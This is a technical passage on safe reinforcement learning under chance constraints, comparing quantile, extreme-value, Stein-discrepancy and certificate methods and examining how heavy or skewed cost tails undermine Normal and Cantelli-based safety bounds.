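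A limit on CVaR also rules out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. Jung and colleagues argue that the choice between CVaR and a quantile depends on the purpose. An insurer setting a premium needs the average size of the worst losses, while a company that has to guarantee an accident rate for its self-driving cars needs the quantile. Their algorithm, quantile constrained policy optimization (QCPO), keeps the (1−ε) quantile of the cost return at or below the limit, which is equivalent to the chance constraint.

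The standard formula for adjusting a policy does not apply to a quantile, because a quantile is not an expected value. Jung and colleagues get round this by showing that q(s), the quantile of future cost from state s, is approximately a weighted average of c + γq(s′) over the next states s′. A next state gets more weight if an episode passing through it is more likely to end with a total cost exactly at the quantile. The corresponding formula for expected cost uses a plain average of c + γ × (value at the next state).

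Suppose two next states are equally likely. Their values of c + γq(s′) are 20 and 10, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The plain average is 15 and the weighted average is 17.5. QCPO gets the same result by adding an artificial cost of (weight − 1) × (c + γq(s′)) to each step. The added costs are 10 and −5, which average 2.5 and raise the plain average from 15 to 17.5. The quantile then behaves like an expected total cost, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can reduce it.

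The weights depend on the probability density of future cost near the quantile, where data are scarce. QCPO therefore assumes a shape for the tail. One network predicts a set of quantiles for each state, and others fit a Weibull distribution to the four highest of them:

P(future cost > x) = exp(−(x/b)^m).

Here b sets the scale and m sets the rate of decay. The tail shrinks about as fast as a Normal tail at m = 2 and is exponential at m = 1. When m is below 1, the tail is heavy but still lighter than any power law, so the fit would underestimate a power-law tail far enough out.

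Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15. With ε set to 0.1 and to 0.2, the violation probability settled close to its target, whereas an algorithm that limited only the mean cost violated the limit in about 35 per cent of episodes. QCPO also met its targets better than WCSAC with its Normal critic. But these values of ε are large. A batch of 100 episodes contains about ten violations at ε = 0.1, so the experiments provide little evidence about ε = 0.01 or below. The theory also assumes a deterministic environment and continuously distributed costs, but two of the three tasks place new goals at random and all three count cost in whole contacts with obstacles.

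### Extrapolating from ten episodes

Suppose a designer with ε = 0.01 has 1,000 episodes from one policy. The CVaR estimate is the average of the ten highest episode costs. If the highest were 260 instead of 160, the estimate would rise by 10. The VaR estimate is roughly the tenth-highest cost. For a policy whose violation probability is ε, the number of violations would be around ten, with a standard error of about three.

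Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a way to use more of the data. Choose a high threshold u and look only at the excesses, the amounts by which costs exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(C − u > y, given that C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets how large the excesses are, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum. This result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, is roughly a central limit theorem for tails, because very different distributions lead to the same family of tail shapes.

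Suppose that the 1,000 episodes have a sample mean of 40 and a sample standard deviation of 20, as in the running example. One hundred of them cost more than u = 60, and their excesses have a mean of 16 and a variance of 512. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, give simple formulas for fitting the distribution from these two numbers:

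ξ = (512 − 16²)/(2 × 512) = 0.25,  β = 16 × (512 + 16²)/(2 × 512) = 12.

An episode exceeds 60 with probability 0.1, so the estimated violation probability is

P(C > 100) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.25 × 40/12)^(−4) = 0.0089.

This is 0.89 per cent, compared with 0.135 per cent from the Normal formula and an upper bound of 10 per cent from Cantelli's inequality. Setting the tail probability to 0.01 and solving for the cost gives a VaR of 97.4, so the policy just passes. Its CVaR is 126, so it would fail a limit on CVaR.

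The same fit also gives estimates beyond the worst observed episode, but ξ is hard to estimate precisely from 100 excesses. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, its standard error would be about 0.125, so 0 and 0.5 are both within two standard errors of the estimate. The table keeps the mean excess at 16 and varies ξ.

| Shape ξ | Scale β | P(C > 100) | CVaR at ε = 0.01 | Cost exceeded once in 10,000 episodes |
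|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.82% | 113 | 171 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.89% | 126 | 282 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.82% | 145 | 550 |

The tail's shape hardly affects the estimated probability of a cost above 100, because several observed episodes lie on either side of that value, but it changes the estimate of the cost exceeded in one episode in 10,000 by a factor of three.

The Pareto fit is also only modestly more precise than counting violations. It lowers the standard error for the probability of 0.89 per cent from about 0.30 percentage points to about 0.24. The true probability could easily be above 1 per cent, so passing this test does not show that a policy is safe.

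The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and come from a single fixed policy. The threshold must also be high enough for the Pareto shape to hold, but a higher threshold leaves fewer excesses to fit. Finally, the tail beyond the data must continue the pattern within it. If a robot has a separate kind of crash that costs 1,000 and happens once in 5,000 episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes will probably not include one, and the other excesses would not reveal it.

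### Fitting a tail while the policy changes

Fitting a tail assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy at every update. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of three reasons to avoid fitting tails in reinforcement learning. The other two are that correlations between trajectories reduce the effective sample size, and that capping costs concentrates probability at single values, which a smooth tail cannot match. The designer can collect a large new batch for every policy, but this requires many episodes. The alternatives are to assume more about the tail, reuse old episodes, or stop fitting the tail.

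Davar and colleagues use the parametric tail to minimise CVaR instead of limiting it. At each update they simulate a batch of episodes, fit a Pareto tail and calculate CVaR from it. They then change one policy parameter slightly, simulate again with the same random numbers, and use the difference in CVaR to estimate the gradient. They choose the tail's threshold automatically by testing the fit at 20 levels between the 79th and 98th percentiles. If no threshold fits, they use the average of the worst episodes.

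In a test with a single parameter, CVaR depended on the worst 0.2 per cent of outcomes, or four in each batch of 2,000. The Pareto method approached the best parameter faster than plain averaging, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. The test favoured the Pareto method because the simulated costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

A second test, on hedging a financial option, did not have this advantage. The parameter was the share of one kind of risk to hedge. Davar and colleagues found the best value, about 0.60, by brute force, simulating a million price paths for each candidate. With batches of 1,000 or 10,000 paths, the Pareto method got closer to this value than plain averaging did, especially with the smaller batches, but neither converged to it. Their method also needs an extra batch for every parameter, so a network with 100,000 weights would need 100,000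 extra batches per update. They acknowledge that it suits only policies with few parameters.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the Pareto tail to neural networks. Their algorithm, EVO, fits the distribution to costs above a threshold and requires

u + (β/ξ)[(1 − r)^(−ξ) − 1] ≤ ℓ.

The second term is the r quantile of the fitted excesses. If half of all episodes have a cost return above u, then r = 0.98 corresponds to the 0.99 quantile of the cost return. EVO sets u at the mean cost, so its constraint resembles μ + kσ ≤ ℓ, with a fitted margin in place of kσ. It trains the policy with a CPO-style update, with the limit lowered by this margin.

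The mean is a questionable threshold because the limit theorem applies only to high thresholds. If costs were Normal, for instance, the excesses over the mean would follow half a bell curve, which is not a generalized Pareto distribution. Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto fit their training data better than a Normal distribution did, but they acknowledge that it can fit poorly when the threshold is too low.

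EVO reuses episodes from earlier policies because data is scarce. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This correction is valid for an average but distorts a tail. If an episode with a cost of 100 is now half as likely, it should keep that cost and count half as much, but EVO's formula counts it as a full episode with a cost of 50. EVO also replays rare high-cost and high-reward experiences more often so that the networks learn more from them.

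Gao and colleagues prove that a large enough margin keeps the updated policy's expected cost within the limit. Their phrase "zero violation" refers to this average, so individual episodes may still exceed the limit. They also prove that their quantile estimate has lower variance than ordinary quantile regression, but the proof assumes that both methods have the same number of samples. Their formula halves the variance when the threshold is the median and the target quantile is 0.99. However, only half of the episodes lie above the median, and accounting for this removes nearly all of the gain. Any real improvement must come from the assumed Pareto shape or the reused episodes.

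In their experiments on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six training seeds, EVO brought average costs under the limit and kept them there. Fitting the tail to only ten samples was enough on one task, but another needed about 20. A Pareto shape estimated from ten samples is very uncertain, so these results may depend more on the extra margin than on the accuracy of the fit.

### Comparing costs with a safe reference

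Chemingui and colleagues published SteinGate in July 2026 as an alternative to fitting a tail. The designer specifies an acceptable cost distribution in advance, and the algorithm checks whether recent episodes are consistent with it.

SteinGate first divides each episode's cost by the limit and replaces anything above 1 with 1, so every episode at or over the limit gets the same value. The reference distribution then has three parts: a share of episodes with zero cost, a share at 1, and a smooth curve for the costs in between. SteinGate calculates

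U = R + λ(A + B + wD).

R is the risk under the reference. A is the agent's shortfall in zero-cost episodes compared with the reference, and B is its excess of episodes at the limit of 1. For example, if the reference has 50 per cent of episodes at zero and 1 per cent at the limit, while the agent has 40 and 3 per cent, then A = 0.10 and B = 0.02. More zero-cost episodes or fewer violations than the reference add nothing. D measures how far the in-between costs are from the smooth curve, w is the share of episodes in that range, and λ sets how cautious the test is.

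D comes from a result by the statistician Charles Stein. If X has density p, then for any suitable smooth function f,

E[f′(X) + f(X)p′(X)/p(X)] = 0.

If the average of this expression over the observed costs is far from zero, those costs probably did not come from p. The kernelized Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a standard family of functions. A trainer can calculate it from the observed costs and the formula for p, without estimating the density of the agent's costs.

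SteinGate trains the policy for reward alone when U is at or below the designer's risk threshold. Otherwise, it ignores reward and reduces cost. Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within the threshold with high probability if λ is large enough relative to the change in the policy. They compared SteinGate with EVO and CPO on four tasks, using six seeds. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit over the last fifth of training and the average reward in those episodes.

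| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| PointCircle | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| CarGoal | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| CarCircle | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned more reward on every task, with the largest gains on the two goal tasks. CPO, which constrains the mean, exceeded the limit in between a fifth and three quarters of episodes. On PointGoal, both tail-based methods would narrowly fail to meet a chance constraint with ε = 0.01.

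The method is still limited by the shortage of violations. It estimates the share of episodes at the limit by counting, and Chemingui and colleagues tested it with batches of 8, 16 and 32 episodes. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a violation in each episode, 72 per cent of batches of 32 will contain none. In those batches, the method has to detect the risk from ordinary costs drifting away from the reference. This works if costs rise gradually towards the limit, but not if the robot usually has a low cost and occasionally crashes.

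SteinGate also replaces every cost above the limit with 1, which discards how severe each violation was, so it suits a chance constraint better than a limit on CVaR. Comparing in-between costs can also penalise a policy for being safer than the reference, because D rises with any mismatch. Chemingui and colleagues treat a persistently high U as a sign that the designer may need to relax the reference. In their tests, changing the shape of the smooth curve had little effect on cost, although a stricter curve reduced reward.

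### Training on the violation probability itself

Some researchers work with the violation probability without first turning it into a quantile or a tail. Chen and colleagues consider the probability that an agent stays inside a safe set of states for a whole episode. This covers a limit on the cost return if the running cost is part of the state, since the agent is then safe as long as that cost is at most ℓ. Their gradient is

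∇P(safe) = E[G × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where G is 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make the action at step t more likely. The formula therefore reinforces every action in a safe episode and ignores unsafe episodes altogether.

A poor policy may have almost no safe episodes to learn from, and a good policy may have too few unsafe ones. The sum of the ∇log π terms averages to zero over all episodes, so the safe episodes' contribution to that average must cancel the unsafe episodes' contribution. If a policy has ten violations in 1,000 episodes, the useful signal again comes from those ten. Chen and colleagues improve the estimate by replacing G with two factors for each step: whether the episode has been safe so far, and a critic's prediction of the probability that it will stay safe. The agent can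 then learn from the steps before a failure, and from near misses if the critic detects them.

They also bound how much more reward the agent can get under the probability constraint than under its usual substitute, a limit of ε on the expected number of unsafe steps. The gain is at most ε times the substitute's multiplier, which measures how quickly reward rises as the limit is loosened. For a very small ε, training directly on the probability constraint is worthwhile only when safety severely restricts reward.

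Chance constraints can also make it best to choose actions at random. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, under mild conditions, some optimal policy needs only a biased coin toss between two actions in each state. Suppose that a risky route gives a reward of 10 and fails 3 per cent of the time, while a safe route gives a reward of 4 and never fails. If the allowed failure probability is ε = 0.01, an agent that always takes the same route must take the safe one. An agent that takes the risky route a third of the time also meets the constraint, and its average reward is 6.

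In Shen and colleagues' navigation example, the direct path ran between two dangerous areas. When the permitted violation probability was 17 per cent, the best policy they found without coin tosses went round the areas and had an average reward of 0.87, compared with 1.83 for the coin-tossing policy. The advantage disappeared at about 22 per cent, because the agent could then take the direct path every time. For larger problems, they train several policies under different limits on expected cost, then mix two of them. The result about coin tosses is exact, but this training method again relies on a surrogate, expected cost.

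Lu and Yi keep the exact constraint and solve for the violation probability step by step. In September 2026 they introduced Bellman distributional certificates, tables that give the probability of exceeding the limit from each state s, remaining budget b and time h:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − c, h + 1).

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and c is the cost of the chosen action a. At the end of the episode, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. For example, if an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state where the violation probability is 0.02, and a 10% chance of leading to one where it is 0.20, the action's violation probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, which can only overstate the risk. When they have to estimate the transition probabilities from data, they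 use the worst ones consistent with that data.

The same data can certify every policy, including one chosen after looking at the results. The earlier method of Yi, Lu and Wu, in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, simulated each policy separately to check it. With 20 states and three actions, there are already about 3.5 billion policies that assign one action to each state. The amount of data that method needed grew with the square of the number of states, while the amount the new method needs grows in proportion to the number of states. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

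They tested the certificates on controlling a battery in a simulated 14-node power grid, allowing at most a 15 per cent chance of overloading the lines too much. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials. They compared it with a surrogate that limited the expected cost tightly enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the chance constraint. The surrogate needed much more data, returning no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, but with perfect knowledge of the grid its reward would have been only about 0.2 per cent lower.

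The guarantee applies only to problems with finitely many states, each with few possible successors. It also assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal certified policy, and Lu and Yi do not claim that this step is fast. For larger problems they offer a policy-gradient version that tests its final policy on fresh episodes and reports "unresolved" if the policy fails. With a safety margin of half a percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 295,000 test episodes. Far fewer can be enough if the policy is far inside its limit, since 299 fresh episodes without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below 1 per cent.

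## Whether the costs of trained policies look Normal

Few published measurements exist, but most suggest that the costs of trained policies are skewed and lumpy, and that the Normal formula can badly underestimate the probability of rare violations. They do not show that the variance is infinite, which would be a different problem. If cost returns were close to Normal, designers would have little reason to accept Cantelli's much larger safety factor or to run the extra episodes needed to measure the tail.

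### Violations that a Normal tail would almost rule out

For policies trained with Canary, which uses the Cantelli surrogate, Tangri and Calliess calculated how many standard deviations lay between each policy's mean cost and its limit. The median was 6.1 in EcoAnt, where the cost is the energy a four-legged robot uses, and 5.0 in PointGoal, where a robot drives among hazards. If costs were Normal, the probabilities of exceeding the limit at those distances would be around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The policies actually exceeded their limits in 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of episodes, about two million and thirty thousand times as often.

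The table compares these rates with what other distributions would give at the same distances.

| Shape of the cost return | EcoAnt, 6.1 standard deviations | PointGoal, 5.0 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Shifted exponential | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| Measured rate | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Cantelli's bound | 2.6% | 3.8% |

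Both policies violated their limits more often than even the Student t and exponential distributions predict. In PointGoal, the measured rate is at least a quarter of the highest rate possible for any distribution with this mean and variance.

Errors in the estimated moments are unlikely to explain the gap. A Normal distribution would produce the measured rates only if the limits were 2.9 and 2.3 standard deviations above the means, which would require the true standard deviations to be more than twice the estimates. A few bad training updates are also an unlikely cause, although the policies were still changing while Tangri and Calliess measured them. If a tenth of the updates had produced all the violations, the standard deviation of the violation probability over time would have been three times its mean. It was smaller than the mean on both tasks.

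A violation in PointGoal lies at least five standard deviations above the mean, so its squared distance from the mean is at least 25 times the variance. At a rate of 1.1 per cent, violations must therefore account for more than a quarter of the variance. The kurtosis, a standard measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread, must be at least 0.011 × 5⁴, or about 6.9, compared with 3 for a Normal distribution.

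The EcoAnt result is the more surprising of the two. The robot uses energy at every step, so its cost return is a sum of many small terms, where the central limit theorem should help most. Perhaps the robot occasionally falls into a position where it thrashes for a long time, which would make the costs of many steps rise together.

### Curves fitted to the costs

Gao and colleagues, who developed EVO, fitted both a Normal and a generalized Pareto distribution to cumulative costs from their training environment. In their plot, the Pareto curve follows the tail more closely. The comparison gives the Pareto an advantage, because its two parameters describe only the tail, while the Normal's two describe the whole distribution.

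A good Pareto fit is evidence against a Normal distribution, but it is evidence for a power law only if the shape parameter ξ is reliably positive.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) studies how to learn a cost function from preferences when the true costs are unknown. It plots the true costs in a Goal task and describes them as "distinctly heavy-tailed". The costs learned by a standard preference model were distributed fairly symmetrically, even though the true distribution had a long right tail. A designer who looked only at the learned costs could wrongly conclude that a Normal distribution was adequate.

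### QCPO against WCSAC

Training experiments are a more practical test because they show whether an algorithm that assumes Normal costs keeps violations within the threshold. Jung and colleagues compared QCPO with WCSAC and its Normal critic at ε = 0.1 and 0.2. They trained each method with ten random seeds on tasks with different amounts of randomness.

| Task | What varies at random | Did WCSAC meet the threshold? |
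|---|---|---|
| SimpleButtonEnv | The robot's starting position | Yes |
| DynamicEnv | Positions of the robot, three hazards and each new goal | No |
| GremlinEnv | The same, with five hazards and three moving obstacles | No |
| DynamicButtonEnv | Positions of the robot and buttons, and which button is the next goal | No |

QCPO kept the violation probability close to its target on all four tasks. If WCSAC's critic had been accurate and the costs Normal, its limit on CVaR would have kept the violation probability below the target, at about 4 per cent for ε = 0.1 and 8 per cent for ε = 0.2.

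The two algorithms differ in many ways besides the Normal assumption, and WCSAC's critic may also have misjudged the mean, so this comparison does not isolate the assumption's effect. Jung and colleagues therefore ran another version of WCSAC on DynamicEnv with a Weibull distribution in place of the Normal, and it met the threshold at both values of ε. This result is the best evidence so far that the Normal shape itself can cause a trained policy to violate its constraint. However, it comes from a single task, and the Weibull version might have succeeded because its estimates were higher rather than more accurate.

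QCPO, which also uses a Weibull tail, met thresholds of 0.05 and 0.02 on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv, though it needed more training. A tail that can shrink more slowly than a Normal one therefore seems adequate for these tasks, at least down to ε = 0.02.

### A lump at zero and a long right side

The distribution of cost returns in these benchmarks often has a spike at zero, a spread of moderate costs and a long right tail. Chemingui and colleagues describe clusters of episodes with no cost. The spike at the cost limit in their distributions comes only from SteinGate's capping.

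A trained policy can have zero cost in almost every episode. When Keswani and colleagues tested a version of WCSAC on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the average cost was 0.00. Costs cannot be negative, so this average means the robot essentially never broke the limit.

The cost distribution can have a second peak at high values if a robot gets stuck in a hazard and incurs a cost at every step until time runs out. The task's design can also make outcomes cluster, as in the driving task of Tang and colleagues, which has a fixed penalty for a collision.

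The navigation results that Yang and colleagues published with WCSAC show how poorly a Normal distribution can describe such costs. Their SAC-Lagrangian policy had a mean cost of 14.3, nearly all of it from the worst tenth of episodes, which averaged 141.8. The gap between that tenth and the rest implies a standard deviation of at least 42. A Normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give more than a third of episodes a negative cost, but costs cannot be negative.

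### How Normal parts make a skewed whole

Costs can have this kind of shape even if they are Normal within each layout. Suppose 98 per cent of layouts are easy, with a mean cost of 49, and 2 per cent are crowded, with a mean cost of 100. Within each kind of layout, costs are Normal with a standard deviation of 7.

The overall mean is 0.98 × 49 + 0.02 × 100 ≈ 50. The overall variance is the variance within layouts plus the variance between their means:

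7² + 0.98 × 0.02 × (100 − 49)² = 49 + 51 = 100.

The overall standard deviation is therefore 10, and a limit of 100 lies five standard deviations above the mean. Half of the episodes in crowded layouts exceed this limit, so the violation probability is 1 per cent. These figures almost match Canary's results on PointGoal, where the limit was also 100. The costs in PointGoal may have a different structure, but the example shows that one unusual layout in 50 can produce such a result.

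The error in the Normal formula depends heavily on ε. The table shows the cost that episodes in the example exceed with probability ε.

| ε | Normal formula | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 66 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 81 | 112 |

The formula is slightly too conservative at ε = 0.1 and 0.05, because the crowded layouts inflate σ but are too rare to determine the quantile. At ε = 0.01 they do determine it, and the formula's estimate is 27 units too low. Checking the formula only at ε = 0.05 would not reveal this underestimate.

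WCSAC fits a separate Normal for each state and action, so it avoids part of this problem if the robot's sensors can detect a crowded layout. But in the tasks where WCSAC failed, new goals appeared at random during the episode, so the future cost was still a mixture even when the sensors detected everything around the robot. This may be why WCSAC met its threshold only in SimpleButtonEnv, where the objects never move. That task was also the easiest, so the experiment can't show which of the two differences explains the result.

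### Where the Normal formula works

The success on SimpleButtonEnv shows that an algorithm that assumes Normal costs can control violations when ε is 0.1 or 0.2. Yang and colleagues' Normal critic also succeeded on the task with one fixed hazard and in the game with near-Normal totals. In each case, the layout varied little or the total was a sum of many independent amounts.

These successes do not show that the costs were Normal. On SimpleButtonEnv, Jung and colleagues found violation probabilities below or close to the threshold, but accurate Normal estimates should have kept them below half of it. The extra margin from using CVaR may therefore have hidden an error in the assumed shape of the cost distribution.

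In more recent tests by Keswani and colleagues, WCSAC's mean cost was under the limit of 25 on nine of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This looks encouraging, but it hardly tests the Normal formula, because they used the later version of WCSAC, which has a quantile critic, and because a low mean is weak evidence about the tail.

For a fixed layout and an ε of 0.1 or more, the Normal formula is therefore a reasonable starting point, and a few hundred test episodes are enough to check it. At ε = 0.01 or below, Canary's results are a strong reason to measure the violation rate directly rather than rely on the formula alone.

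### Skewed costs and heavy tails

Costs in these benchmarks cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the length of an episode caps them, at 1,000 in Jung and colleagues' tasks. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for skewed costs.

A cap on costs makes all their moments finite. If costs lie between 0 and 1,000 and have a mean of 15, their variance is at most 15 × 985 = 14,775, so their standard deviation is at most 122. A policy reaches this maximum if every episode costs either 0 or 1,000. Cantelli's inequality therefore applies to any policy in a task with capped costs, provided that the designer uses the true mean and variance. The Normal formula fails on these benchmarks because the costs are not Normally distributed, even though their variance is finite.

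The example with easy and crowded layouts does not have a heavy tail either. Beyond a cost of 100, its tail shrinks as fast as that of a Normal with a standard deviation of 7. Mixing Normals can produce a power law, but only if their means or variances vary without limit. The Student t distribution, for example, is a mixture of Normals with the same mean and different variances.

Capped costs can still look like a power law over the range a designer can observe. Suppose that costs start at 1 and follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5 up to a cap of 1,000. Only about three episodes in 100,000 would reach the cap, so a sample of 1,000 episodes would probably look the same with or without it. The variance would be finite but would depend mainly on the cap. Raising the cap to 10,000 would roughly triple the mean square of the costs while leaving almost every episode's cost unchanged.

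## What heavy tails do to the formulas

A cost return C has a power-law tail with tail index α if P(C > x) shrinks in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. The average of C^p is finite when p is below α and infinite otherwise, so the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Whether α is above 4 affects how fast a designer can estimate the variance from test episodes.

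### The Normal formula fails at every tail index

The Normal safety factor only roughly doubles, from 2.33 to 4.75, as ε falls from 0.01 to 0.000001. With a power-law tail, the cost that a policy exceeds with probability ε grows like ε^(−1/α). For α = 3, it becomes more than 21 times larger over the same range.

A Pareto cost return with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 3 has P(C > x) = x^(−3), a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The table shows how often a policy with this cost return exceeds its limit when the limit is exactly μ + kσ, so that the policy only just satisfies the mean-variance constraint.

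| Violations allowed | Actual violations, Normal k | Actual violations, Cantelli k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 147 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 1,035 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 684,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 177 | 1 in 653 million |

Under the Normal formula, tightening ε from one in a hundred to one in a million makes violations only about four times rarer. At one in a million, the policy breaks its limit more than 5,000 times as often as the designer allowed. The formula fails this way for every power-law tail, but with a larger α the failure starts at a smaller ε.

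When α is above 2, Cantelli's inequality holds but becomes more over-cautious as ε shrinks, because its safety factor grows like ε^(−1/2), faster than the required ε^(−1/α). The two rates become equal as α approaches 2.

### Infinite variance

When α is 2 or less, σ is infinite and Cantelli's inequality gives no useful bound. The true value of μ + kσ is also infinite, so no such policy satisfies the surrogate, even if it easily meets the chance constraint. For example, a Pareto cost return with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5 exceeds 100 in only one episode in 1,000, so it meets a chance constraint with a limit of 100 and ε = 0.01. Its CVaR at that ε is finite, at about 65, because CVaR requires only a finite mean.

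Every finite sample has a finite variance, so the software returns a number even when the true σ is infinite, and the policy may pass. The main warning sign is that the estimate doesn't converge as episodes are added. For α between 1 and 2, the typical sample standard deviation grows like n^(1/α − 1/2), where n is the number of episodes. With α = 1.5, a thousand times as many episodes make it only about three times larger, and most of the growth comes in sudden jumps when an episode sets a new record cost. A designer with a few thousand episodes could easily mistake this for ordinary noise.

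Fitting a generalized Pareto tail can detect infinite variance, but only if the fitting method allows for it. Davar and colleagues point out that their formulas, which match the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses, require a shape ξ below 0.5, or equivalently an α above 2. The formulas set ξ to 1/2 − Ȳ²/(2S²), which is always below 0.5, so they would give a finite variance even for data with an α of 1.5. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this restriction.

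### How slowly the sample variance converges

Cantelli's inequality needs only a finite variance, but the designer still has to estimate that variance. The sample variance is essentially an average of squared costs, and if costs have a tail index of α, their squares have a tail index of α/2. When α is between 2 and 4, the squares have a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the typical error shrinks like n^(2/α − 1), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2).

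| Tail index α | Error of the sample variance | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2.5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 2.1 | n^(−1/21) | about 2 million times |
| 2 or less | does not converge | |

The error is also lopsided, because most samples underestimate the variance and a few greatly overestimate it. For a Pareto cost return with a minimum of 1 and α = 2.5, the largest cost in 1,000 episodes is typically about 18, but costs above 18 account for 23 per cent of the true mean square. With a million episodes, the largest cost is typically about 290, and costs above that still account for 6 per cent. An underestimated variance makes the policy look safer than it is, and Cantelli's large k multiplies the error.

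A better estimator can't avoid the slow rate. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reviews the limits on estimating a mean when only moments up to order 1 + a are finite, with a between 0 and 1. For every estimator, some such distribution produces an error of order n^(−a/(1+a)). Applying this result to squared costs gives the rate in the table.

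Tangri and Calliess's argument that the Cantelli condition has low noise also fails when α is 4 or less, because it needs C⁴ to have a finite mean.

### A catastrophe missing from the sample

The guarantee can fail even when costs are bounded and every moment is finite. Suppose a policy's cost is 10 in almost every episode but 10,000 once in 10,000 episodes. The limit is ℓ = 100, and the designer allows one violation in 100,000 episodes, so ε = 10⁻⁵. The policy violates the limit ten times as often as the designer allows.

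Using the true moments in Cantelli's inequality reveals the problem. The mean is 11, the standard deviation is about 100 and k is 316, so μ + kσ is about 31,600, far above the limit.

Suppose the designer estimates the moments from 1,000 test episodes. The probability that none of them contains the catastrophe is 0.9999^1000, or 90 per cent. In that case every observed cost is 10, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the left-hand side of the surrogate is 10, so the policy passes by a wide margin. If the sample contains one catastrophe, its standard deviation is about 316 and the policy fails. No sample of 1,000 gives a value close to the true standard deviation.

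The example depends on ordinary episodes having almost identical costs. Since k is 316, an ordinary standard deviation of 0.3 would push the left-hand side above 100, and the designer would reject the policy because of ordinary variation rather than catastrophes. This accidental protection disappears at larger values of ε. With ε = 0.001, ordinary costs with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a catastrophe once in 500 episodes, a sample of 200 episodes contains no catastrophe 67 per cent of the time. When that happens, the left-hand side is about 73, so the designer accepts a policy that violates its limit twice as often as allowed.

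Tests that don't use the mean and variance can fail in the same way. In 90 per cent of samples of 1,000 episodes, the first policy produces exactly the same data as a harmless policy that always costs 10. Any test that accepts the harmless policy after 1,000 episodes must therefore accept the dangerous one at least 90 per cent of the time. Lugosi and Mendelson use the same idea to prove that no mean estimator can beat a certain accuracy. They construct two distributions that are zero except for a rare large value, positive in one and negative in the other. Samples from both often contain only zeros, and an estimator must then return the same answer for both.

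To rule out the catastrophe, the designer needs more episodes or knowledge from another source. About 30,000 episodes would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the catastrophe at least once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below 10⁻⁵, the designer would need about 300,000 episodes without a violation.

### Chebyshev bounds for estimated moments

One repair is to use a Chebyshev inequality that accounts for the mean and variance being estimates. Saw, Yang and Mo published one in 1984, and it holds even if the true mean and variance don't exist.

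The reasoning starts from N test episodes and one future episode, all independent runs of the same fixed policy. The future episode is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 costs. Those costs form a finite list, which certainly has a mean and a variance, so Cantelli's inequality limits the share of the list that can lie far above its average. In terms of the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of the N test episodes (with σ̂² as the average squared distance from μ̂), this gives

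P(C > μ̂ + λσ̂) ≤ (N + 1 + λ²)/(N + 1 + λ² + Nλ²),

where C is the cost of the future episode. As N grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/(1 + λ²), which is Cantelli's bound. As λ grows, it approaches 1/(N + 1) and never falls below it. The future episode has a one in N + 1 chance of being the worst of the whole list, and the other N episodes cannot show how much worse it might be.

Setting the bound equal to ε gives an adjusted safety factor of k√((N + 1)/(N − k²)), where k is Cantelli's factor.

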